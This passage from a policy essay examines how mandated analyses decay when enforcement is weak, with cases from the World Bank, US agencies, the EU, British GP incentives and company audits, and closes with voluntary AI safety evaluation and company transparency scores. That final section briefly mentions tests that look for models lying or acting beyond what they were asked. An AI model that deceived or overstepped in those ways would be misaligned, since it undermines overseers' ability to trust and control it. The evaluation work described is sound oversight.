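The sum for 1975 is 0.86 × 0.79 + 0.14 × 0, or 68 percent. The sum for 2007 is 0.44 × 0.61 + 0.56 × 0.06, or 30 percent. The fall was 37 percentage points before rounding.

In the evaluators' breakdown, a little more than half of the fall came from a change in what the Bank financed. The five sectors' share of projects shrank, and that decline, multiplied by the gap between the two groups' rates in 2007, accounts for 23 points. The decline in the five sectors' own rate, multiplied by their 1975 share of projects, accounts for another 15. A slight improvement in other sectors offsets 1 point.

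This division depends on which year's figures are used as weights. If the change in shares is weighted by the 1975 rates, and the changes in rates by the 2007 shares, the shift between sectors accounts for 33 of the 37 points. The 1975 figures also cover only 65 projects. But coverage clearly fell within the five sectors too, from about 90 percent in the early 1970s to just over 50 percent in the 2000s.

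The policy did not exempt schools and clinics, so the shift towards them does not excuse the missing analyses. It exempted only projects whose benefits staff could not measure in money, and those still needed a cost-effectiveness analysis. Of 166 investment projects that closed in fiscal year 2008, 93 had no rate of return at either the start or the end. For 60 of these, staff gave no explanation or merely wrote that the question did not apply. They invoked cost-effectiveness for 24, but at most one of those included a real comparison of different ways to reach the same goal. Some staff called a project cost-effective because it had used competitive bidding or spent less than planned.

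Some benefits, such as better record-keeping in health centres, are hard to value. But only 1 percent of education projects had an estimated rate of return at the start, even though economists can estimate what more schooling adds to a child's later earnings.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis Theory versus Practice at the World Bank 1960 to 2015*, Ward (2019) offers an explanation closer to the view that only unused analysis disappears. The method the Bank adopted in 1975 suited factories and infrastructure in countries where trade barriers distorted prices. It became less useful as the barriers came down, private investors returned to financing industry, and aid moved towards public goods. In the 1990s some people at the Bank pushed for a more suitable method, but they produced only a manual and guidelines, not the university-press book that people usually took as a sign of official policy.

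This fits the shift between sectors well. It is less convincing as a reason to approve a project without comparing its costs and benefits, since a better method was available.

### Analysis after the decision

Much of the analysis that was still done did little to inform decisions. The evaluators interviewed 51 randomly chosen project leaders. Only five said cost-benefit analysis carried significant weight when the Bank was identifying projects, and 18 said it did during preparation. Eighty-two percent said it had never been the key criterion for funding a project. Fourteen knew of results that had been changed at the request of a key decision-maker.

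Staff also gained little from doing the analysis carefully. Ninety-two percent of project leaders said it did not improve their chances of promotion, and they reported that directors rarely showed interest in it. Senior managers paid much more attention to procurement, financial management and safeguards (the rules meant to prevent harm to people and the environment). Project leaders concentrated on those, much as USAID's managers had concentrated on compulsory monitoring.

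The World Bank's evaluation group rates projects itself, so the Bank's records, unlike USAID's, can be used to check whether failing projects went unanalyzed more often. Among projects that started with a rate of return, staff were less likely to recalculate it at closing if the group rated the project unsatisfactory. The gap averaged 18 percentage points up to 1987 and 24 points afterwards. Of 1,299 projects that had closed since 1990 with a reported final rate of return, only 24 had a negative one.

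This fits the cost argument's prediction about embarrassing findings, but doesn't prove that staff hid them, because failing projects also tended to have worse data.

The evidence that quality declined is weaker. Reviewers rated the economic analysis acceptable or good in 54 percent of large projects from 2007 and 2008, compared with an average of 70 percent in three reviews from the 1990s. But the share rated very poor fell from 7 to 1 percent, and a note in the same World Bank study describes quality as roughly unchanged over ten years. Some of the faults were also old. A 1992 review had already found that forecasts assumed everything would go according to plan, and the later reviewers found the same.

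Analysis was better where staff had tools that made it easier. Standard spreadsheets for road projects automatically compare alternatives, and 24 of 28 transport projects discussed alternatives acceptably. Outside transport and energy, only 18 of 58 projects did.

### What the missing analysis was worth

A typical analysis took 18 days and cost about $16,000. The evaluators estimated that avoiding a mistake or choosing a better project could be worth as much as 10 percent of a project's cost, or $1 million on a $10 million project. An analysis with a 2 percent chance of achieving that would be worth $20,000 on average, more than it costs. But if the Bank has already decided to go ahead, that chance may be close to zero and the money may be wasted.

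The value of the analysis therefore depended heavily on when staff did it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, another American aid agency, required cost-benefit evidence before its investment committee made a funding decision, and the committee had rejected projects because of that evidence. At the World Bank, the analysis arrived too late to influence decisions, so project leaders were unlikely to mind going without it.

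Borrowing countries and project leaders also had reasons to want the analysis. At a 1992 conference, borrowing countries asked the Bank to be less involved in designing projects but to insist on rigorous analysis as much as before. Among project leaders, 88 percent thought that lessons from the final analysis should influence future projects, though the evaluators found that staff rarely used them that way.

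Performance ratings rose from the mid-1990s in sectors that did the analysis, but showed no clear trend elsewhere. Among projects that reported a rate of return, the median doubled from 12 percent in the late 1980s to 24 percent in 2008. *Learning at Scale*, by Lall, Su and Vagliasindi, also found that returns rose over a similar period across 2,500 Bank-financed infrastructure projects.

The evaluators suggest that sectors accustomed to measuring results may learn from them, but the figures do not establish this. Market reforms and economic growth in the borrowing countries can statistically account for most of the rise in returns. Missing figures for bad projects may also have made the rise look larger than it was.

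### Management's reply

The Bank's management agreed that the analysis needed to improve, but argued that compliance was much better than the study implied. Management reviewed the 795 investment projects approved between July 2007 and December 2009 and found that more than half had a rate of return. After examining a random sample of 120 of the others, it concluded that at least 72 percent of all the projects met the policy. Another 12 percent had acceptable analysis that needed more rigour.

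Some recovery is plausible, because these projects were newer and more of them were for infrastructure. But management also counted projects that used an alternative to a rate of return. According to an internal Bank document, 54 percent of projects had a rate of return, including 10 percent where it covered only part of the project. To reach 72 percent, almost two-fifths of the remaining projects must have met the alternative standard. The evaluators had found at most one proper cost-effectiveness analysis among 93 older projects, so management was probably applying a looser test.

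The Bank's executive directors, who represent its member countries, could have enforced the policy because they approved the projects, and every appraisal document had a compulsory section on economic analysis. When a committee of directors discussed the study in July 2010, members found it unacceptable that staff disregarded Bank policies. They asked why management had not acted on a decline that they dated to 1989–90, though the directors had kept approving projects throughout that time.

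### Federalism assessments

American agencies did even less of the analysis that President Reagan ordered in 1987 to protect the states from federal interference. Under his Executive Order 12612, an official in each agency decided which policies had "sufficient federalism implications" to need an assessment, and the order did not define "sufficient". The assessment had to cover, among other things, any extra costs for the states, and the agency had to send it to OMB with the regulation.

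GAO's *Federalism* (1999) examined the 11,414 final rules that agencies covered by the order issued between April 1996 and December 1998. Only five had an assessment, including one on the sale of cigarettes to children and two on marine sanctuaries. Agencies mentioned the order in about 26 percent of the rules, usually in a standard sentence saying that no assessment was necessary.

Major rules, such as those with a $100 million effect on the economy, are a better denominator than all 11,414 rules, because many of the 11,414 were routine and did not affect the states.

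| Rules counted | Number | With an assessment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All final rules | 11,414 | 5 | 0.04% |
| Major rules | 117 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Major rules that agencies said would affect state and local governments | 37 | At most 1 | At most 2.7% |
| Major rules that would override conflicting state and local laws | 21 | At most 1 | At most 4.8% |

Nobody can say exactly how many assessments agencies should have done. A rule can affect a state only slightly, and the agencies replied that these rules fell below the threshold. At least one of the four state and local government organisations that GAO consulted thought most of the 117 major rules needed an assessment. Even if only a quarter of the 37 needed one, agencies omitted at least eight out of nine required assessments.

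The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows how far an agency could raise the threshold. Its guidance required an assessment only if a rule met four tests. One was that the rule affected all or most states, although the order covered effects on states "individually or collectively". EPA issued more than 1,900 rules in the period, and none had an assessment. GAO thought EPA's approach appeared allowable because the order left the decision to agencies.

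OMB was supposed to make sure that agencies followed the order, but its officials said they had taken little specific action. OMB could hold back a regulation with a weak cost-benefit analysis, so it had the means to insist on federalism assessments too. It said that agencies dealt with federalism in their cost-benefit studies where appropriate. Some agencies may have done this instead of preparing separate assessments, but GAO counted only separate assessments and would have missed it.

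When President Clinton issued a replacement order in May 1998, representatives of state and local governments objected to its content and to the lack of consultation, and he suspended it in August. Their objections kept the old order in force, but agencies still did not carry it out.

The order may never have had much effect. The acting head of OMB's regulatory office suggested that agencies had ignored it because they expected a replacement, but he also said that no administration, including Reagan's, had implemented it to any significant extent. Without figures for earlier years, the evidence better supports the view that agencies never widely followed the order than that they stopped following it.

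### The European Commission's urgent proposals

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes how the Commission came to exempt its urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming from impact assessments, which compare the effects of different policy options. Nobody disputed that these proposals would normally have needed one.

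The Commission could produce little evidence of how it had decided to skip the required analyses. For the sustainability proposal, it had an email from a senior official that gave no reason. For the other proposals, it had no written decision and argued that its leaders must have agreed to the exemption because they approved the later steps.

The farm case was the clearest example of hollowing. The Commission proposed the law on 15 March 2024, and EU legislators adopted it within two months. The analytical document meant to replace the impact assessment came out more than nine months after the proposal, so legislators voted without it. The Commission had consulted only the four main farming organisations, although the law relaxed environmental rules.

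The Commission argued that the Better Regulation rules were not binding law and expressly allowed exceptions. Farmers were protesting across Europe, sometimes violently, and it thought the law's quick adoption confirmed the urgency. That is a reasonable case for proposing the law quickly, but not for publishing the evidence so late. The Commission blamed the delay on the urgency and on the fact that the document also covered other initiatives.

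The Ombudsman found that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission maintained that it had objective reasons to act urgently. It promised to record and explain future exemptions and to set minimum contents for analytical documents, but kept the three-month deadline for publishing them.

When the European Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026, she still had doubts. The promised records seemed to cover only exemptions that departments requested, but in these cases the instruction had come from the Commission's leadership. She also worried that urgent procedures could become the normal way of making EU law. She can criticise the Commission and make recommendations, but cannot block a proposal.

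The three complaints are evidence that somebody wanted the missing impact assessments. The complainants pointed out that the European Parliament considered it necessary to carry out substitute assessments of the smuggling proposals. Three complaints are too few to calculate a coverage rate or to tell whether exemptions have become more common.

### Which predictions hold up

The claim that only unused analysis disappears is hard to reconcile with the Parliament's decision to do the work itself. It fits the World Bank better, because managers there had largely stopped using cost-benefit analysis to choose projects. But they could not use findings that arrived after the decision, so the decay partly caused the lack of use.

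The enforcement view fits all three cases, because nobody outside the agencies consistently penalised the omissions. But this is weaker support than it seems, since none of the cases includes a period of strict enforcement for comparison. The closest comparison is OMB's different treatment of cost-benefit analysis and federalism assessments, which suggests that an enforcer has to care about the particular analysis as well as have power over the agency.

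At the World Bank, 58 percent of transport projects had a rate of return at the start, compared with only 1 percent of education projects. The effort required can explain this gap, since the benefits of a road are easier to measure and the spreadsheets already existed. Enforcement cannot explain it, because both sectors answered to the same directors under the same policy. The risk of embarrassment also explains why staff recalculated returns less often for poor projects. When enforcement is weak, staff seem most likely to keep doing analysis that is easy and unlikely to embarrass anyone.

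## What happens when a duty is lifted for some and kept for others

Comparing the number of USAID evaluations before and after 1995 can't separate the effect of the rule change from the effects of staff cuts and larger contracts in the same years. A comparison group that keeps the duty but goes through the same budget cuts and changes of priority can help separate them.

Suppose an aid agency stops requiring evaluations of its health projects, keeps requiring them for its education projects, and loses part of its budget in the same year. The coverage rate falls from 80 to 45 percent in health and from 80 to 70 percent in education. Looking at health alone, the rule change seems to have cost 35 percentage points. But education lost 10 points with its rule intact, so the better estimate is 25:

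**effect = (change where the duty ended) − (change where it continued) = −35 − (−10) = −25 points**

Comparing the two groups assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if the rule had stayed. They might not have, for example if the agency exempted health projects because evaluations of them were already in decline. Figures for earlier years would show that. A harder problem arises if evaluators who no longer have to study health projects move to education. Education's coverage then holds up better than it would have otherwise, so the estimated effect of lifting the rule is too large.

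The closest real cases come from medicine, company law and American regulation.

### Payments to British general practices

British general practices are mostly small businesses, owned by doctors, that provide publicly funded care under contract. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying them for meeting targets on a long list of measures, such as the share of diabetic patients whose feet they had examined. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, originally supplied 20 to 25 percent of practices' income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). In 2014 the payments ended for many measures and continued for others.

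Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, tracked 12 quality measures that lost their financial incentives and six that kept them. Using electronic records from 2010 to 2017 for 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients, they compared results after 2014 with what the earlier trend predicted. All 12 measures that lost incentives fell in the first year, while the other six changed little.

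The falls varied widely. In the first year, records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62.3 percentage points, while records of whether patients smoked dropped by only 5.8. Most of the losses lasted. *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018), written for the University of Dundee, reports that after three years lifestyle advice was down 71.6 points and advice before pregnancy for patients with epilepsy was down 65.9. Thyroid tests were down 9.2 points.

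Doctors disputed what these figures meant. Andrew Green of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, argued in the Pulse article *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims* that the study measured the recording of care, and that the care itself may not have changed. He also thought some of the work had never been worth doing every year, such as cholesterol tests for diabetic patients already doing well on treatment. This second point is the medical version of the argument that only unused analysis disappears.

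The first point is persuasive for advice, which a doctor can give without recording it, but less so for laboratory tests, whose results enter the record automatically. The rate of a standard blood sugar test for patients with serious mental illness was down 37.5 points after three years, and less careful note-taking can't easily explain that. Minchin's team read the smaller falls in core clinical work as real changes in care and treated the much larger falls in recorded advice with caution.

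Another weakness is that officials stopped paying for measures on which practices already did well, or which seemed less important, so the 12 may have differed from the six in other ways. Scotland offers a better comparison. It abolished the whole scheme in 2016 to reduce bureaucracy, while England kept it, and it went on collecting the data for three years. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 measures in the two countries. The table shows how far Scotland had fallen relative to England after three years.

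| Measure | Relative fall (percentage points) | How it enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for patients with serious mental illness | 40.2 | Staff tick a box |
| Foot screening for diabetic patients | 22.8 | Staff tick a box |
| Blood pressure under control, patients with hypertension | 13.7 | Staff enter a number, or mention it in free text that the scheme doesn't count |
| Blood sugar under control, loosest of three targets | 5.0 | Laboratory results arrive automatically |
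| Blood-thinning treatment for heart disease | 1.4 (not statistically significant) | Almost all prescriptions are electronic |

Measures that depended more on somebody choosing to record them fell further. Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably did a little harm to actual care and more to the records.

The care plan is the item most like an analysis requirement, because the practice had to write a plan for each patient and agree it with the patient or family where appropriate. The share of Scottish patients with a recorded plan fell from 65 percent in 2013–14 to 24 percent in 2018–19. Some of the lost plans may not have been worth much, since practices were paid for recording that a plan existed and did not have to show that it was any good.

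Ho and colleagues reviewed research on the whole scheme and found a median fall of 12.8 points across 31 measures three years after a payment ended. Most of those measures come from the two studies above, so the review doesn't independently confirm their findings. A separate and more useful study, *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024), also found a large drop in weight checks for patients with serious mental illness when the payment stopped. It also tracked what happened when the payment returned, which makes it harder to blame the drop on some other event in the same year.

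The review also found that introducing a payment raised results above earlier trends by a median of 6.1 points after one year, but only 0.7 after three. For measures with data on both changes, results fell at least as much when payment ended as they had risen when it began. Ho's team suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation. If requirements have a similar effect, an organisation could do less analysis after a requirement is abolished than if it had never had one. The evidence for this is thin, though, because practices were already improving before 2004, and some had little room to improve further.

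The British practices were paid for the work but broke no rule if they skipped it. In the inequality b + p·s ≥ c, losing a payment has the same effect as losing an expected sanction of equal size, because either loss reduces what the official or doctor gains by doing the work. But people may also obey a rule out of habit or because they think they should, so work might decline more slowly after a duty is repealed than after a payment ends. Practices could also drop their small, frequent tasks at once, while an agency may have an evaluation under contract for a year or more. The British figures are therefore more useful for predicting which work will be dropped first than how much will be dropped.

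The effect of lifting a duty also depends on what replaces it. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local officials let practices leave the national scheme without losing money if they joined a local one that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, found that 29 of the 36 practices left and that the reduction was small. Because these practices had chosen to leave and still had targets to meet, their results provide little evidence of what happens when a requirement ends and nothing replaces it.

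### Companies that could stop their audits

An audit is an independent accountant's check of a company's accounts. The argument for making it compulsory is again about cost, because the company pays for reliable accounts while lenders and possible investors share the benefit.

Britain made audits optional for many small private companies in 2004. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), studied 5,139 companies that had to be audited in 2003 but no longer did. In the first year, 3,440 of them (67 percent) kept having audits and 1,699 stopped.

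Companies that dropped their audits had already been spending less on them. Their average audit fee in 2003 was £4,270, compared with £5,680 for companies that continued, according to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, Lennox's summary for Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA. The gap remained after controlling for company size and choice of audit firm. Lennox thinks the companies that left had been spending as little as they could on a compulsory audit. If cheaper audits were also less thorough, some had lost substance before they were dropped, and the loss of scrutiny was smaller than the 33 percent fall in coverage suggests.

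Credit ratings then improved for companies that kept the audit and worsened for those that dropped it, after adjusting for the economy and for changes in each company's size and performance. The improvement is the more surprising result, because these companies were audited in both years and the only new information was that they had wanted the audit.

A company that keeps an audit the law no longer requires can show lenders that it is careful, which economists call signalling. Suppose a lender deals with 100 companies. Sixty are careful and have a 2 percent chance of failing to repay, while the other 40 have a 7 percent chance. If the law makes all 100 have an audit, the lender can't use audits to tell them apart, so it charges everyone for the average risk of 4 percent. If audits become voluntary and only the careful companies keep them, the lender can charge those 60 for a 2 percent risk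 and the other 40 for a 7 percent risk. The careful companies then borrow more cheaply, even though their accounts haven't changed.

A voluntary audit signals lower risk only if riskier companies don't buy one too. They may decide that the fee outweighs the savings from cheaper credit, or fear what an auditor would find. If they all bought audits, the lender would again charge every company a rate based on average risk.

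The ratings of the companies that stopped being audited are harder to interpret. These companies lost the assurance an audit gives, and they also revealed that they didn't want one. Either could have lowered their ratings, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Lennox treats the signal as an argument against compulsory audits, because a universal rule hides which companies would have volunteered. But when audits are optional, outsiders no longer get audited accounts from the unwilling companies, whose accounts may need checking most. The credit ratings don't measure that loss. A lender can respond by charging more, but someone without that leverage, such as a small supplier owed money by the company, may just lose the information.

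This study has no comparison group of companies that still had to have an audit. That gap matters less here than it did at USAID, because the law had required audits of all 1,699 companies and none could have stopped without the exemption. But a stronger or weaker economy might have changed how many companies used the exemption, and the 67 percent figure covers only the first year.

The result applies to government only where somebody rewards an organisation for volunteering. A company that keeps its audit gets a better credit rating, but a department that evaluates a programme voluntarily may gain nothing, or may produce a bad result that its critics can use. The nearest equivalent in government is a budget office that favours requests backed by evidence, as Canada's Treasury Board analysts did. Outsiders also have less reason to trust departments' analysis than an audit by a separate firm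 working to professional standards, because departments write or commission much of it themselves.

### American agencies with and without the duty

Until 2025, the presidential orders on cost-benefit analysis covered cabinet departments and other executive agencies but not the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose heads a president could traditionally remove only for a good reason. The independent agencies look like a good comparison group because both kinds of agency wrote major rules under the same presidents and Congresses.

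The executive agencies' record is weaker than their duty might suggest. The table uses counts from OMB (2019, 2021, 2023) and OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025). It leaves out rules that OMB lists as transfers, such as changes to Medicare payments. The last two summaries have no category for rules with neither figure.

| Fiscal years | Costs and benefits both in dollars | Only one in dollars | Neither | Share with both |
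|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 | 33 | 5 | 30% |
| 2017 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 19% |
| 2020–22 | 31 | 61 | No category | 34% |
| 2023 | 19 | 11 | No category | 63% |

Where agencies gave only one figure, it was nearly always the cost.

Independent agencies did worse on this measure. The Mercatus Center, a research centre often critical of regulation, examined an OMB report covering 2007 to 2016 and found that none of the 137 rules with dollar estimates of both costs and benefits came from an independent agency.

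The gap is much smaller on a looser measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit and Other Analysis Requirements in the Rulemaking Process* reports that independent agencies gave at least some information on costs or benefits for 76 of the 118 major rules (64 percent) they issued in fiscal years 2003 to 2012. Executive agencies put a dollar figure on costs, benefits or both for 91 percent of the rules in the table for 2016, and for 74 percent in 2017. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the years differ and a dollar figure is a stricter test than "some information". They suggest that agencies without the general duty still did a fair amount of analysis but rarely put a value on benefits.

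Many independent agencies still had some duties. *Benefit-Cost Analysis at Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2013), from ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, explains that the agencies' statutes vary widely. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must publish a formal analysis before issuing certain rules. The SEC must consider efficiency, competition and capital formation for some of its rules, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no formal requirement for most of its rules. Comparing the two kinds of agency therefore understates the effect of having no duties at all.

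Their different tasks probably have the opposite effect, making the duty look more powerful than it is. An environmental agency can estimate how many illnesses a pollution limit will prevent, but a financial regulator may be trying to prevent a crisis that happens once in several decades. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits of such rules in dollars. It has an interest in saying so because it opposes the requirement, but OMB also accepts that some benefits, such as privacy, are very hard to value.

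A comparison within the independent agencies avoids part of this problem. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies to them as well as to executive agencies, and OMB reports that because of the act, they have largely estimated the costs of disclosure rules in dollars. They generally have not done so for rules that change how markets work, where the act does not require it. However, hours spent filling in forms are easier to price than changes in a market, which may explain some of the difference.

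Encouragement seems to have had a limited effect. In 2011 President Obama asked independent agencies to follow the principles that bound executive ones, and the Federal Communications Commission responded by using more cost-benefit analysis. But according to figures quoted at a U.S. Senate hearing, only 10 of the 16 major rules that independent agencies issued in 2014 (63 percent) had some information on costs or benefits. That is almost the same as the rate for 2003 to 2012, though 16 rules are too few to exclude a modest improvement.

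### The order of February 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ended independent agencies' exemption from White House review. His order, published in the Federal Register (2025), requires all agencies, including "so-called independent agencies", to submit significant rules to OMB's regulatory office before publishing them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) makes an exception for monetary policy.

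The order gave independent agencies a reviewer that could hold up a rule, but a president still had limited power over an agency head who resisted. The Supreme Court removed most of that limit on 29 June 2026, when it ruled that the president can dismiss these officials at will. The government's regulatory plan published that July was the first to include independent agencies, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Aims to Eliminate a Record Number of Regulations* (2026). At the end of August the SEC sent three significant proposals to OMB's regulatory office. The office can take up to 90 days but has usually reviewed SEC proposals much faster, according to Mondaq's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026). A quick review may mean that the analysis was good, or that the White House already supported the rule.

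All the counts above predate the order, so they can't show whether it has produced more analysis. Researchers could test this by comparing the change at independent agencies with the change at executive agencies, which were already under review. They would have to allow for changes in the kind of rules agencies write. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reports that the July plan listed 702 existing rules for elimination. The costs that a repeal saves may be easier to put in dollars than the protection it removes, so an increase in the share of rules with dollar figures could come partly from more repeals.

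## Safety evaluation by AI developers without a legal duty

The leading AI developers began testing their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, so their record shows what happens to analysis that is voluntary from the start.

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model questions or tasks and study its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some tests measure abilities such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things the model wasn't asked to do. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 published frameworks. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine define the abilities that would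 pose a severe risk, and eight set conditions for halting development.

The developer's own staff and executives read the results first and decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Customers, researchers and officials can also read results in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and limitations. A developer pays for its own tests, but most of the harm from a danger it missed could fall on people outside the company.

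### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following year. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to have outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, to report publicly on what their models could do, and to guard their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

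The commitments in the first version applied only to models more powerful than any already released by any company. If the best released model scored 100 on some scale, a company whose own best model scored 80 could release one that scored 95 without the commitments applying. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test anything. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one.

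Neither version penalized noncompliance, and nobody had the job of checking for it. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the commitments were norms rather than rules.

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, so at most 60 percent of the signatories had done so. The French developer Mistral signed the commitments but still had not published a framework in mid-2026.

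### Sharing results with the government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the US federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place.

The number of AI developers with federal testing agreements rose from two to five after the reporting duty ended. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024 with a federal institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson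 described the two older partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The agreements also let government staff test a model themselves before its release, whereas the 2023 order required developers to report on their own tests. It is harder for a developer to slant the results when the government runs the tests.

Outsiders can't tell how many models the government has examined, even when developers have agreed to testing. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. His order did not give officials the power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential.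 Neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. In one known case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

Developers may also have cooperated because they feared stricter government action. The May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a requirement to clear new models before release. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its launch, citing national security. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor has good reason to let officials test its next model early, even if no law requires it. The expected sanction p·s in the inequality b + p·s ≥ c was therefore not zero.

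In September 2026, executives of six companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, signed another set of voluntary promises to monitor what their systems could do and whether those systems followed human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess.

### Scoring companies against the White House commitments

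Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most detailed check on the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. On red-teaming, for example, they asked whether the company attacked its own models, whether outsiders did so, and whether the exercise covered the listed risks. A company scored a point on each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. They scored 16 companies, making 480 judgements in total.

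The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only months before the cutoff. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, scored at least 60 percent.

Protection of model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent. The 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points on its three questions, and 11 of them earned none. Good security is expensive, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company has it, so under the cost argument, we would expect neglect here.

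But the low score may partly reflect secrecy. A company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues counted a lack of public evidence as a failure in every case, so their 54 percent measures demonstrated compliance, and actual compliance could be higher.

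The study scored the companies only once, so it can't show decay. It also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, since some would have tested their models anyway.

### The fall in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards AI companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

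The averages for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable because Wan's team changed the indicators substantially for 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI tied for last place with 14 points.

The way the researchers chose companies matters even more. In 2024 the index covered 14 companies that had agreed to submit a report on their own practices. In 2025 it covered 13, but only seven submitted reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves. The 2024 average therefore came from volunteers, a self-selected group like the more careful British companies that kept their audits. The three lowest scorers in 2025, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, were all among the six that submitted no report.

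Following the same companies from one year to the next removes part of this problem.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

These six developers lost an average of 15.5 points, but Meta and Mistral account for more than two-thirds of the total. The other four lost about 7 points each, which the new indicators alone might explain. Anthropic and Mistral also did not submit a report in 2025. This is a small lapse, but part of their fall may come from the absence of information they would have disclosed in a report.

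Decline is clearest when a company stops disclosing something it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found similar cases, so some of the decline is real, though how much is unclear.

Most of the index covers other subjects, but on safety evaluation Wan's team found that companies still tested their main models extensively and usually published results. However, companies often gave too few details for outsiders to repeat a test, and only some let outsiders test a model before its release. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can do well on a test if it has already seen the answers. This is closer to hollowing than to a lapse, although no earlier figures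 show that the tests were once easier to check.

The index covered five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, and all of them scored in the middle. Wan's team suggest that these developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. An organisation that produces analysis for appearances would behave in much the same way.

### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 for its Summer 2026 index. It drew mostly on public documents and sent the nine developers a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area results.

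| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
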